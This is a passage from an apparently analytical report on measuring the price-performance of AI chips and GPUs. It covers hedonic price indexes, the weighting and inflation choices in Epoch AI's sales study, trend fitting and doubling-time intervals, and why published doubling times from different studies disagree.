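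Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics rebuilt the regression and found a similar fall in prices, 45% a year. The fall shrank to 30% when they replaced the SPEC score for single tasks with one for many tasks at once, although Byrne and colleagues had reported that this change made little difference. When they included both scores and seven chip specifications, the fall was only 9%. This is probably because chips with high single-task scores also had more cores and memory, which buyers were paying for too. The simple regression attributed the whole price premium to the score, so it overstated both *b* and the fall in prices.

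Adams and Sawyer provide a rough check that doesn't require a regression. Among Intel chips priced at $200 to $299, the average score on PassMark, another benchmark, rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or 12% a year at a roughly constant price. The average includes older chips still on sale, so it may lag behind the newest ones. Overall, a yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices of 10% to 30% has better support than either 6% or 42%.

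### What the Bureau of Labor Statistics does now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) describes the hedonic regression procedure that the bureau adopted for desktop microprocessors with its January 2018 data. Each quarter, statisticians fit a model to chips from that quarter and the one before. They test different combinations of specifications by predicting the prices of chips left out of the sample, and keep the combination with the smallest errors. The PassMark score always stays in the model because it may capture improvements that the specifications miss.

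The first model estimated a price rise of 0.7% from 81 observations. The standard error was about 6 percentage points, so the data were consistent with anything from an 11% fall to a 13% rise in one quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics extended the method to server microprocessors that July, using SPEC scores (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors*, 2018). The first estimate for server microprocessors was no change, with an equally large error.

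Adams and Sawyer tested whether a more elaborate model would do better by comparing four hedonic formulas in simulated chip markets based on Intel's data. For the last quarter of 2017, the formulas estimated price falls of 1.7% to 2.1%, and the economists found no reason to treat any one of them as the true rate. With samples as small as the bureau's, the simplest formula was the most accurate, but its typical error was still 1.1 percentage points, more than half the price change it was meant to measure. The bureau also leaves out chips more than 15 months old, which has a similar effect to Byrne and colleagues' use of early prices.

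In January 2024 the bureau added a correction for a bias that comes from working with logarithms. A regression on log prices predicts an average log price, and converting that back into dollars gives a figure below the average price. The gap is larger when prices are more scattered. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) gives the new formula:

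quality-adjusted price change = e^*d* × (τ₂ ÷ τ₁) − 1

τ₁ is the average of e^residual across the chips in the first quarter, and τ₂ is the same average for the second. A residual is the difference between a chip's actual log price and the model's prediction. If *d* is −0.05, τ₁ is 1.02 and τ₂ is 1.03, the old formula gives a fall of 4.9% and the new one 3.9%. If prices are equally scattered in both quarters, the correction cancels out. Adams and Sawyer's paper prints the correction as an added term instead of a multiplier, so analysts should use the official version.

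### Whether any official index covers accelerators

The 2024 notice applies to desktop, notebook and server microprocessors. It doesn't mention GPUs or other accelerators, and the US government doesn't appear to publish a separate price index for them. Their prices may affect broader indexes, but the bureau doesn't disclose which products it samples.

The PPI for electronic computers is the index most likely to mislead. It stood at 100.3 in April 2026, compared with 100 in February 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026). Epoch AI's sales study found that price-performance grew 45% a year, which is equivalent to the price of computing falling 31% a year. An index falling at that rate would have dropped from 100 to about 31 over the same period.

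The PPI for electronic computers tracks US manufacturers' prices for whole machines, including laptops and desktops. It excludes GPUs sold on their own, which count as semiconductors, and racks assembled in Mexico or Taiwan, which count as imports. A narrower index for servers and mainframes is more relevant to AI hardware, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the same value, 99.761, for every month from October 2025 to May 2026. This suggests that the sample is small or that the reported prices come from fixed contracts. The same index fell by 12% a year from 2004 to 2013 and by less than 1% a year after that.

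Other official indexes show prices rising. The table includes the producer price index for semiconductors from the FRED Blog's *AI investment and semiconductor prices*, import prices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Import Price Index (End Use): Computers, Peripherals and Semiconductors* (2026), and two series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP: *Imports of goods* (2026) and *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers* (2026).

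| Index | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PPI, electronic computers | February 2023 to April 2026 | +0.3% |
| PPI, semiconductors and other components | January to May 2026 | +19% |
| Import prices, computers and semiconductors | June to October 2026 | +11% |
| Price index for imported computers and parts | First quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | +8% |
| Price index for final sales of computers | First quarter of 2026 | +13.9% at an annual rate |

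The jump in memory prices probably explains part of these increases. The increases don't show that computing per dollar on AI chips fell, because none of these indexes isolates AI chips or adjusts specifically for their performance.

### Studies of GPUs and cloud services

There seem to be no hedonic studies of data-center GPUs, perhaps mainly because data are scarce. Del Sozzo and colleagues had prices for only 68 GPUs across all years, while the bureau's first hedonic desktop model had more observations than that from two quarters.

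In *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, Byrne, Corrado and Sichel adjusted cloud prices for quality using Amazon's own score for the processing power of its servers. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics later tried the same approach on prices from Amazon, Microsoft and Google for 2017 to 2019. In six of eight quarterly comparisons for Amazon, the estimated price change was exactly zero. The other two showed a 3% fall and a 7% rise, both within the margin of error. The models covered processors, memory and storage but not GPUs, and Amazon has since stopped publishing its score.

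A hedonic index of GPU rents would face the same flat posted prices, and it would also have to control for contract length.

### What depends on the index

The price of computers bought by businesses fell by an average of 14% a year from 1959 to 2017, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026). But in 2025, the price rose in three of four quarters, according to the Bureau's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026).

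If a price index misses improvements in quality, measured real investment will be too low. Bureau of Economic Analysis figures show that US imports of computers and parts rose 43%, from an annual rate of $304 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $436 billion in the fourth. The official price index for these goods rose 2.5%, so the measured quantity rose 40%. If their quality-adjusted price had instead been falling by 24% a year, the rate that Baily's team found for computing, the quantity would have risen 76%. Applying that rate to all the imports gives an upper limit, because they include laptops and ordinary parts as well as AI hardware.

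The effect on GDP is much smaller. An imported server adds to investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import, so correcting its price in both places leaves GDP about the same. Byrne and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for microprocessors, most of which go into other products and don't count in GDP directly. But if a server is built in the United States for a US company, a lower quality-adjusted price would raise measured real GDP.

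Adjusting chip prices for quality would also change how economists explain growth. They attribute part of growth to increases in labor and equipment, and the rest to total factor productivity. Suppose income from AI equipment is 1% of national income, and the quality-adjusted quantity of that equipment grows 20 percentage points faster each year than official figures show. Economists using those figures would then wrongly attribute to total factor productivity 0.2 percentage points of annual growth that came from equipment.

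One objection to rapid quality-adjusted price declines is that they overstate what users gain. A desktop processor with twice the SPEC score doesn't make a writer twice as productive, and an accelerator with twice the peak FLOP/s rarely finishes a job in half the time. The writer's smaller gain doesn't make the price index wrong, because the index measures the price of a given amount of performance, not how much users benefit from it.

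The second part is a serious problem for indexes based on peak figures, and it supports Byrne and colleagues' case for measuring performance as users experience it. But using benchmarks doesn't always make the measured price fall more slowly, because the GB300 gains more on some benchmarks than in peak throughput.

### The GB300 and the H100 in a price index

An index that used early prices would compare the H100's 2023 price of $30,000 with the GB300's 2025 price of $42,000. On that basis, the GB300 costs 1.4 times as much as the H100, compared with 1.63 times when both prices are from 2025. The table assumes that *b* is 1. It uses Nvidia's bandwidth figures of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 8 for the GB300. It also uses the MLPerf fine-tuning result, which has the H200 in place of the H100.

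| Measure of quality | GB300 relative to H100 | Quality-adjusted price change | Quality per dollar, GB300 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 | −41% | 1.7× |
| Dense FP16 | 2.5 | −45% | 1.8× |
| TPP | 3.8 | −63% | 2.7× |
| MLPerf fine-tuning | 5.4 | −74% | 3.9× |

Estimating *b* from actual prices would change these answers a lot. Across the H100, GB200 and GB300 at Epoch AI's 2025 prices, each doubling of TPP raises the price by about 30%, which makes *b* about 0.38. The GB300's higher TPP then justifies a price 1.66 times the H100's, so the quality-adjusted price falls by only 16% instead of 63%, and a dollar buys 1.2 times as much quality.

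That lower result isn't reliable because it rests on only three chips, and Epoch AI derived the GB300's price from the GB200's, so part of *b* is an assumption. The H100's price may also have stayed too high for its performance, the same problem that led Byrne and colleagues to drop older chips' prices. With so few chips and such uncertain prices, an analyst should divide price by measured speed on a named workload instead of using a regression.

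## Fitting a trend and stating a doubling time

An analyst fitting a trend to price-performance figures for single chips has to choose which chips to include, how to weight them and which years to cover. These choices can change the result as much as the prices do. Epoch AI's 2026 study of chip sales is a good example because its formula and quarterly figures are public. It covers 24 chips over the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025. Epoch AI found that total processing performance (TPP) per dollar grew 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

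### Which chips to include

An analyst can include every chip on the market, the best chip of each year, or only the chips used for AI. Studies define "best" differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues pick the Nvidia GPU with the highest average peak performance across FP16, FP32 and FP64. FP16 performance grew 69% a year for these top GPUs and 62% for the whole range, while prices rose 23% a year for the top GPUs and 15% for the whole range. Performance per dollar therefore grew slightly more slowly for the top GPUs, at about 38% a year instead of 41%. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) defines top GPUs as those with the most FLOP/s per dollar in a given month, which aren't necessarily the most powerful.

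Limiting the sample to AI chips removes graphics cards that no AI developer would buy, but it leaves fewer observations. In the 2022 study, the 95% interval for the doubling time was 2.24 to 2.72 years for all 470 GPUs and 1.54 to 3.13 years for the 26 commonly used in machine learning. Our World in Data (2025) also limits its series to GPUs that trained notable models or were designed for machine learning, and excludes TPUs. Epoch AI's sales study includes TPUs but not chips from Cerebras, Groq, Microsoft or Meta, whose sales it doesn't track.

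### Weighting chips by spending

Epoch AI calculates each quarter's average with this formula:

TPP per dollar = sum of (TPP of each chip × units sold) ÷ sum of (price of each chip × units sold)

The published table gives spending and TPP per dollar instead of units, but multiplying those two columns gives the same total. These are the figures for the last quarter of 2025, with TPP per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price:

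| Chip | Spending, billions | TPP per dollar | Spending × TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | $15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | $32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Trainium2 | $1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e | $1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Other | $9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | $60.12 | | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives 2.32. An H100 at $26,000 provides about 608 billion bit-operations per second per dollar. Multiplying that by 2.32 gives an average for the quarter of about 1,400 billion, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

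A simple average of the six rows would be 2.96, or 27% higher. It would count the TPU v6e, with 3% of spending, as heavily as the GB300, with 53%. Weighting by the number of chips would also give extra weight to cheap ones, since ten TPU v6es cost about as much as one GB300.

Weighting all hardware designs equally suits a study of what engineers can build, because a new design then counts in full from its release. If the study is about what buyers got for their money, it makes sense to weight designs by spending instead.

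### Adjusting for inflation

Epoch AI converts spending into late-2025 dollars with the US consumer price index (CPI). The adjustment raises the growth rate:

1 + real growth = (1 + nominal growth) × (1 + inflation)

Growth was 45% a year in nominal dollars, a doubling time of 1.9 years. Adjusting for inflation of a little under 3% a year raises the growth rate to 49%. The adjustment matters more when the trend is slow. At 3% inflation, nominal growth of 10% becomes real growth of 13%, and the doubling time falls from 7.3 years to 5.6. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave their prices in nominal dollars to make their results easier to compare with published studies of computer and semiconductor prices.

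The price index used for this adjustment should cover prices in general. Deflating with an index of computer or semiconductor prices would remove part of the trend the study is meant to measure.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published no CPI for October 2025, so Epoch AI used only November and December for its last quarter. Any resulting error is far too small to affect the trend.

### Fitted line or endpoints

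If price-performance grows at a constant rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so Epoch AI fits this equation to the 12 quarters:

ln(TPP per dollar) = *a* + *β* × years + error

Refitting it to the published figures gives a *β* of 0.399, which converts to growth of 49% and a doubling time of 1.7 years. (An analyst who numbers the quarters from 1 to 12 gets a slope of 0.0998 and has to multiply it by four.)

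A simpler method uses only the first and last quarters. The average rose from 560 billion to 1,400 billion bit-operations per second per dollar, a factor of 2.5, in 2.75 years:

doubling time = 2.75 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 = 2.1 years

That is growth of 40% a year. Twelve quarterly data points have 11 gaps between them, so they span 2.75 years. Using three years instead would wrongly give a doubling time of 2.3 years.

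According to the World Bank's *Methodologies* page, a fitted rate needn't match the actual growth between any two dates, while an endpoint rate ignores everything in between. Epoch AI's fitted line, for example, rises threefold over a period in which the average rose 2.5-fold. The line starts 22% below the actual figure for the first quarter of 2023.

In that first quarter, buyers spent only $3.8 billion, and nearly a third went to chips in the "other" category with high TPP per dollar, which lifted the average above that of the next three quarters. Starting one quarter later raises the endpoint estimate from 40% to 48% a year and the fitted estimate from 49% to 57%, so one unusual quarter can distort either estimate.

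The doubling time of 2.1 years is better for working out how much more a dollar bought at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023. The 1.7-year figure describes steady growth, and growth was far from steady.

### One generation in a short window

Annual growth jumped from 6% before mid-2024 to roughly 100% afterward because of one product generation, Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Their share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 47% two quarters later and 79% by the end of 2025.

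By then the average had nearly stopped rising. It grew 2.5% in the last quarter, or about 10% a year. It had reached 2.32, almost the same as the GB300's 2.33, so moving all the remaining spending to GB300s would have barely raised it.

The trend over a three-year window that contains one such jump depends heavily on where the window starts and ends. The table shows Epoch AI's line refitted after one change at a time. The price ranges are from Epoch AI, and total spending stays fixed.

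| Change | Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 1.7 |
| 2023 and 2024 only | 19% | 4.0 |
| 2024 and 2025 only | 83% | 1.1 |
| GB200 and GB300 at their highest plausible prices | 44% | 1.9 |
| GB200 and GB300 at their lowest plausible prices | 55% | 1.6 |
| GB300 without its extra FP4 speed | 40% | 2.0 |
| H20 left out | 51% | 1.7 |

An analyst who did the same study a year earlier would have reported a doubling time of 4.0 years. The choice of years matters much more here than the price of Blackwell chips, which is uncertain by more than 10% in either direction.

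In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still described the 49% figure as growth "since 2023." The sales study behind it only covers data through 2025, so it can't show whether growth continued in 2026.

*Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (Chang, Schultz and colleagues, 2023), written for ozone researchers, recommends fitting separate lines when a slope visibly changes. Two rates, 6% and then about 100%, describe this series better than a single 49%. Neither is a sensible forecast, though, because the second came from buyers switching to Blackwell, and most have now switched.

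### When the mix of chips changes

Average TPP per dollar can rise without any chip getting better or cheaper. It rose 24% from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. It would have risen 26% if TPP per dollar had stayed the same in every row of Epoch AI's table and only the spending had changed. The whole gain came from buyers switching products, mostly from the H100 to the GB200.

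That shift reflects technical progress, since the GB200 is a better chip, although the progress shows up only as buyers adopt it. Other shifts have nothing to do with technology. The H20, which Nvidia sold in China, had about a third of the H100's TPP per dollar and accounted for 11% of spending in early 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported that in April the US government began requiring a license to export it to China. By the third quarter, its share of spending was below 1%. Average TPP per dollar rose 42% over those two quarters, but it would have risen only 30% without the H20, so the export rule produced about a quarter of the apparent progress. Over the full three years, the effect nearly disappears because the H20 was absent at both the start and the end.

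Economists call this problem unit value bias. A unit value is total spending divided by total quantity. Epoch AI's measure is the inverse: total TPP divided by total spending. Fast, Fleck and Smith, in *Unit Value Indexes for Exports* (2022), calculated unit values for 123 categories of US exports. Slightly more than half gave poor results because they mixed different goods. Unit values work well for uniform products such as crude oil.

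They work for chips only if a unit of TPP is worth the same on any chip. That is a fair approximation for someone forecasting the whole industry's computing power, but a poor one for a cloud customer, who can't buy a TPU at Google's cost.

A change in accounting can also look like a change in technology. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page says that TPU prices will become an average across all customers once outside sales are included. Outside buyers probably pay more than Google does, so TPP per dollar on TPUs would appear to fall even though the chips hadn't changed.

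### Why the interval is too narrow

Epoch AI calculated its interval by bootstrap resampling. In the usual version, a computer draws 12 quarters at random from the original 12, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a line to them, repeats the process many times and reports the range of the middle 90% of the slopes.

A bootstrap based on random draws works only if each quarter's distance from the trend is independent of its neighbors'. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) explains that random draws destroy any dependence in the original series. Epoch AI doesn't specify which kind of bootstrap it used, but the standard regression formula, which assumes independence, gives the same range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

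The quarters are clearly dependent. The first two are above the fitted line, the next six are below it, and the last four are above it. The correlation between one quarter's distance from the line and the next quarter's is about 0.65.

Neighboring quarters are correlated mainly because new chip generations arrive gradually. Blackwell took more than a year to spread through the market, so one quarter with an unusually high average was likely to be followed by another. Epoch AI's methods add to the correlation. For most chips, Epoch uses the same price in every quarter, so an error in the GB300's price shifts the averages for three quarters in the same direction. Epoch also spreads sales from companies' fiscal periods evenly over calendar quarters, which makes neighboring quarters more alike.

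A common rule of thumb shows how much information is left when neighboring observations have a correlation of *ρ*:

effective observations = number of observations × (1 − *ρ*) ÷ (1 + *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.65, 12 quarters carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. The interval for the growth rate becomes a little over twice as wide, and the doubling time could be between 1.2 and 3.5 years.

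A block bootstrap reduces the problem by drawing blocks of consecutive quarters. In one example, Chang and colleagues set the block length to the fourth root of the number of observations. For 12 quarters, that is about two quarters, much shorter than the Blackwell transition. Blocks of five or six quarters would leave only two separate blocks to draw from. The method does better with long records. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) tested it on simulated monthly temperatures with no acceleration. With blocks of 15 months or more, a test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time gave one about 6% of the time.

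A regression on time treats each deviation from the fitted line as temporary, as if price-performance will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead use a random walk with drift, in which every shock is permanent and later changes build on it. Across 53 technologies, this model gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. It also seems more realistic for chips, since price-performance did not fall back after Blackwell raised it.

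Under this model, the best estimate of growth is the average quarterly change, which depends only on the first and last quarters. The doubling time is therefore the endpoint estimate of about 2.1 years, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 5.4 years. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the large quarterly gains came one after another and the model assumes that quarterly changes are independent.

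The interval for a forecast is wider still, because new shocks will add to the uncertainty about the trend. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, TPP per dollar one year after the series ends would be between 0.94 and 2.1 times its last value in the series.

### Converting and reporting the interval

An analyst should convert each end of a growth interval into a doubling time separately. Growth of 36% a year gives 2.3 years and growth of 66% gives 1.4 years, so the low end of the growth interval gives the high end of the doubling-time interval. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the delta method, an approximation that puts the same margin on both sides of the doubling time. It works well for narrow intervals, but for the random walk it would give 0.8 to 3.3 years instead of 1.3 to 5.4. If the growth interval includes zero, the doubling time has no upper limit.

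Readers also need to check the confidence level. Epoch AI used 95% intervals in 2022 and 90% in 2026, and a 95% interval is about a fifth wider for the same data.

In the sales study, TPP per inflation-adjusted dollar of chip spending rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. A fitted line gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, but a careful summary would add that most of the rise came from one chip generation and that the data fit a long-run doubling time of anywhere from about 1.3 to 5 years.

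### The GB300 and the H100 as a trend

Calculating a doubling time requires a price for each chip from its own time. The GB300's 2.33-fold advantage over the H100 in TPP per dollar can't be used for this, because both prices are from the last quarter of 2025. On Epoch AI's scale, the H100 stood at 0.80 in the first quarter of 2023 and the GB300 at 2.30 in the second quarter of 2025. That is a 2.9-fold gain in 2.25 years, or a doubling time of 1.5 years. Using the 2.33-fold figure over the same period would leave out the fall in the H100's price and give a doubling time of 1.8 years.

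A trend line through only two chips fits them exactly, so there is no scatter from which to calculate an uncertainty interval. However, the price ranges give a minimum width for that interval. With the H100 at $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and the GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000, the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9 years.

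## Why published doubling times disagree

Published doubling times for computing per dollar range from 1.5 to about 5 years, but some of the differences shrink or disappear once the figures are on the same basis.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) tracked online sellers' GPU prices after release. The Median Group had published a much faster trend in 2018, which Epoch AI lists in its 2022 study. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) extended the institute's work on GPUs to TPUs and other AI chips.

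| Study | Chips and years | Price | Performance | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group, 2018 | 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Purchase | FP32 | 1.5, later corrected |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 352 GPUs, 2011–2020 | Online sale prices, 2019 dollars | FP32 | 5.1 |
| Same study | Same source, 2015–2020 | Same | FP16 | 3.0 |
| Same study | Same source, 2015–2020 | Same | FP16 with tensor cores | 1.5 |
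| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Purchase | FP32 | 2.46 |
| Same study | 26 GPUs used in AI | Same | FP32 | 2.07 |
| Same study | 57 GPUs, best value each month | Same | FP32 | 2.95 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | Release or cloud, adjusted for inflation | FP32 | 2.1 |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-center GPUs | Share of a server, adjusted for inflation | FP16 and FP32 | 2.6 |
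| Baily and colleagues, 2025 | Nvidia and AMD GPUs of all classes | Purchase | FP32, ordinary cores | About 2.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | Release, nominal | FP32 | 2.5 |
| Same study | Same | Same | FP16 | 2.0 |
| Same study | Same | Same | FP16 with sparsity | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | Purchase or procurement, 2025 dollars | TPP, weighted by spending | 1.7 |

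Our World in Data publishes an FP32 series in 2024 dollars but gives no growth rate for it.

AI Impacts' page reports that prices fell tenfold in about 17, 10 and 5 years for the three kinds of arithmetic, which converts to the doubling times in the table. Epoch AI's 2022 study lists AI Impacts' doubling times as 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 years. The reason for the difference is unclear, and the original page is the safer source.

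### Faster chips at higher prices

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP32 performance grew 51% a year, compared with 28% in Epoch AI's data. Yet FP32 performance per dollar grew at almost the same rate in both, 31% and 30%. The prices of Nvidia's data-center GPUs rose about 15% a year, which offset most of their faster performance growth (1.51 ÷ 1.15 = 1.31). Epoch AI's two rates imply that prices stayed roughly flat.

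The estimates match partly by chance, because Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal prices while Epoch AI adjusts for inflation. If inflation averaged 2.5% a year, adjusting for it would raise Del Sozzo and colleagues' 31% to 35% and shorten the doubling time from 2.5 years to 2.3. The hardware differs too. Epoch AI's 30% covers leading data-center GPUs and a share of their server costs, whereas its 28% appears to come from a wider set of chips.

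The studies differ more in FP16. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance grows 62% a year and performance per dollar grows 41%, while Epoch AI finds 36% and 30%. Most of this gap comes from tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues use a chip's FP32 speed until 2016, when Nvidia added FP16 hardware, and its tensor-core speed from 2017, so their trend line includes the jump to tensor cores. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* treats the improvement from tensor cores as an addition to the trend.

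A rough calculation shows how much a single jump can add to a fitted line. If chips are spread evenly over a period of *T* years and the jump comes after a share *p* of it, then:

added slope = 6 × ln(jump) × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *T*

In its 2023 study, Epoch AI found that chips were on average about eight times as fast using tensor cores in FP16 as in ordinary FP32. An eightfold jump in 2017 adds 0.17 to the slope of a line fitted to the natural log of price-performance from 2007 to 2025. That would raise Epoch AI's FP32 growth from 28% to 52% a year, closing most of the gap with Del Sozzo and colleagues' 62%. Their narrower choice of chips probably explains much of the rest.

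Both methods are defensible. Tensor cores and ordinary cores share limited space on a chip, so Del Sozzo and colleagues have good reason to count them together when measuring what AI buyers gained. But a forecaster who extends the 41% trend assumes more jumps like the one from tensor cores. Subtracting 0.17 from the slope would leave performance per dollar growing only 19% a year, a doubling time of about four years. That is probably too pessimistic, because Nvidia might not have raised its prices as much without tensor cores.

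Counting sparsity adds another jump in 2020 and raises the annual growth rate from 41% to 50%. The resulting doubling time of 1.7 years matches the one in Epoch AI's 2026 study only by coincidence, because that study uses dense figures.

### What Baily's 24% means

Baily and colleagues report that the price per teraFLOP/s fell 24% a year, but this may not be an ordinary percentage change. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the same team found that performance rose 23% a year while prices fell 1%, which would lower the price per teraFLOP/s by only 20% a year (0.99 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 0.80).

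The numbers are consistent if they are changes in natural logarithms, which economists often quote as percentages. Log changes can be added and subtracted, so a rise of 0.23 in performance and a fall of 0.01 in price give a fall of 0.24 in price per unit of performance.

| Reading of the 24% | Yearly rise in computing per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary percentage fall in price | 32% | 2.5 |
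| Log change in price | 27% | 2.9 |
| Rise in computing per dollar | 24% | 3.2 |

The third reading also fits the components, since 1.23 ÷ 0.99 is 1.24, but it would mean the team mislabeled a rise as a fall. The log change is the most likely explanation, so 2.9 years is the best estimate of the doubling time.

That is still close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' 2.5 years for FP32, even though the two teams measured very different things. Baily's team took its data from TechPowerUp, an online hardware database that includes laptop and gaming GPUs and mostly lists the speed of ordinary cores. The chips in Baily's data improved slowly at steady prices, while Nvidia's data-center GPUs improved quickly and became much more expensive.

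### From 2.5 years to 5

AI Impacts' FP32 doubling time is twice Epoch AI's. Figures from the two studies allow an approximate reconciliation:

| Basis | FP32 doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, best value each month | 3.0 |
| AI Impacts, best value at release prices, 2007–2020 | 3.8 |
| AI Impacts, best value at release prices, 2011–2019 | 4.1 |
| AI Impacts, near-best value at online sale prices, 2011–2020 | 5.1 |

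The second step, from 3.0 to 3.8, is the hardest to explain. AI Impacts collected its own list of GPUs and suspected that the list was missing many. In its data, the best value at release prices had not improved since 2017. It offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could find a better deal, and nobody claimed the money.

The last step lengthens the doubling time, even though sale prices include discounts on older chips, because discounts make a trend steeper only if they grow over time. The best sale price at the start of 2011 was already lower than the best release price, so it had less room to fall. Cryptocurrency mining, which pushed up GPU prices in 2017, explains little of the gap, since ending the series in 2016 shortens the doubling time only slightly, to 4.8 years.

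AI Impacts preferred sale prices because they are closer to what people paid. That makes sense for someone buying a few gaming cards, but the data came from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, so they are a poor guide to what a cloud company pays for accelerators.

The Median Group corrected its estimated doubling time of 1.5 years after Epoch AI reported problems with it. Epoch AI kept the group's data on individual GPUs but dropped everything from before 2006, partly because it couldn't check the performance figures. Of the 15 older entries Epoch AI lists, 14 had no FLOP/s figure on their data sheets. The original 1.5 years still appears in Epoch AI's table of earlier work, but it is no longer a current estimate.

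### Agreement between studies that share data

Several studies give a doubling time near 2.5 years, but they are not independent. Epoch AI's 2022 dataset combined the Median Group's GPUs with a larger academic collection, and its 2023 study reused that collection for general GPUs. Our World in Data takes its figures from Epoch AI's hardware database. Del Sozzo and colleagues took some of their prices from Epoch AI, and both they and Baily's team used TechPowerUp. An error in one of these sources could affect several published trends.

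Epoch AI's 2023 study also mixes two kinds of price. For a chip with a release price, it spreads the cost over two years of use. For a chip that companies only rent out, such as a TPU, it estimates the cost from Google's cloud price, assuming a 40% profit margin. Spreading the purchase price over four years instead would double the computing per dollar of purchased chips but leave the rented ones unchanged, so the measured growth would slow if the rented chips are mostly recent.

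The study measures price-performance in FP32 per dollar, which Epoch AI warns is biased against specialized AI chips, whose main advantage is in lower-precision arithmetic. The best chip in the study by this measure was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card.

Epoch AI's 2024 update, by Rahman, avoids mixing purchase and rental prices by adding a share of the price of an eight-GPU server to each GPU's price. This would not change the growth rate if the rest of the server always made up the same share of the total price. The update also adjusts for inflation with an industry producer price index instead of consumer prices. If that index rose one percentage point a year faster than consumer prices, growth of 29% would become 30%, which would shorten the doubling time by about 0.1 years.

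### How much each choice matters

Comparisons within a study are the best way to isolate the effect of one choice, because most of the other choices stay the same. The equal-weighting figure below comes from refitting the 2026 study's published quarterly data with every row counted equally.

| Choice | Change | Doubling time (years) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | FP32 to FP16 | 2.5 to 2.0 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
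| Tensor cores | Left out to included, FP16 | 3.0 to 1.5 | AI Impacts |
| Sparsity | Left out to included, FP16 | 2.0 to 1.7 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Sample | All GPUs to those used in AI | 2.5 to 2.1 | Epoch AI, 2022 |
| Sample | All GPUs to best value each month | 2.5 to 3.0 | Epoch AI, 2022 |
| Weighting | By spending to equal | 1.7 to 1.4 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Window | 2023–2024 to 2024–2025 | 4.0 to 1.1 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
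| Price basis | Release to online sale | 4.1 to 5.1 | AI Impacts |
| Inflation | Nominal to real | 1.9 to 1.7 | Epoch AI, 2026 |

The time window and the treatment of tensor cores affect doubling times the most. A two-year window is an extreme case, but estimates from longer windows can also differ widely. In an earlier analysis, AI Impacts found that FP32 prices fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017, compared with every 4 years over the previous quarter century. Those rates imply doubling times of 3.0 to 4.8 years for the later period and 1.2 years for the earlier one.

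These effects can't simply be added together, because they depend on the dataset. Precision matters less in Epoch AI's 2022 data, which included many cards without tensor cores. Switching from FP32 to FP16 there shortens the doubling time only from 2.46 years to 2.30. Equal weighting shortens the doubling time in the 2026 study because it gives more weight to Google's and Amazon's chips, which Epoch AI prices at procurement cost. In a study limited to Nvidia's GPUs, equal weighting could lengthen it.

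### Which gaps are within the margin of error

Epoch AI's 95% interval for all GPUs in 2022 was 2.24 to 2.72 years. That includes Rahman's 2.6 and the 2.5 that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP32, so the three estimates are consistent. The interval for the 26 GPUs used in AI, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes every figure in the first table from 1.7 to 3.0, so those GPUs give little basis for choosing among them.

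Epoch AI's 2022 interval for the FP16 doubling time was 1.69 to 3.62 years, which includes both Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate of 2.0 years and AI Impacts' estimate of 3.0. Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate is more precise than Epoch AI's. Their regression line accounts for about 90% of the variation in log FP16 performance per dollar across 68 GPUs, which implies a 90% interval of roughly 1.9 to 2.2 years under the usual regression assumptions.

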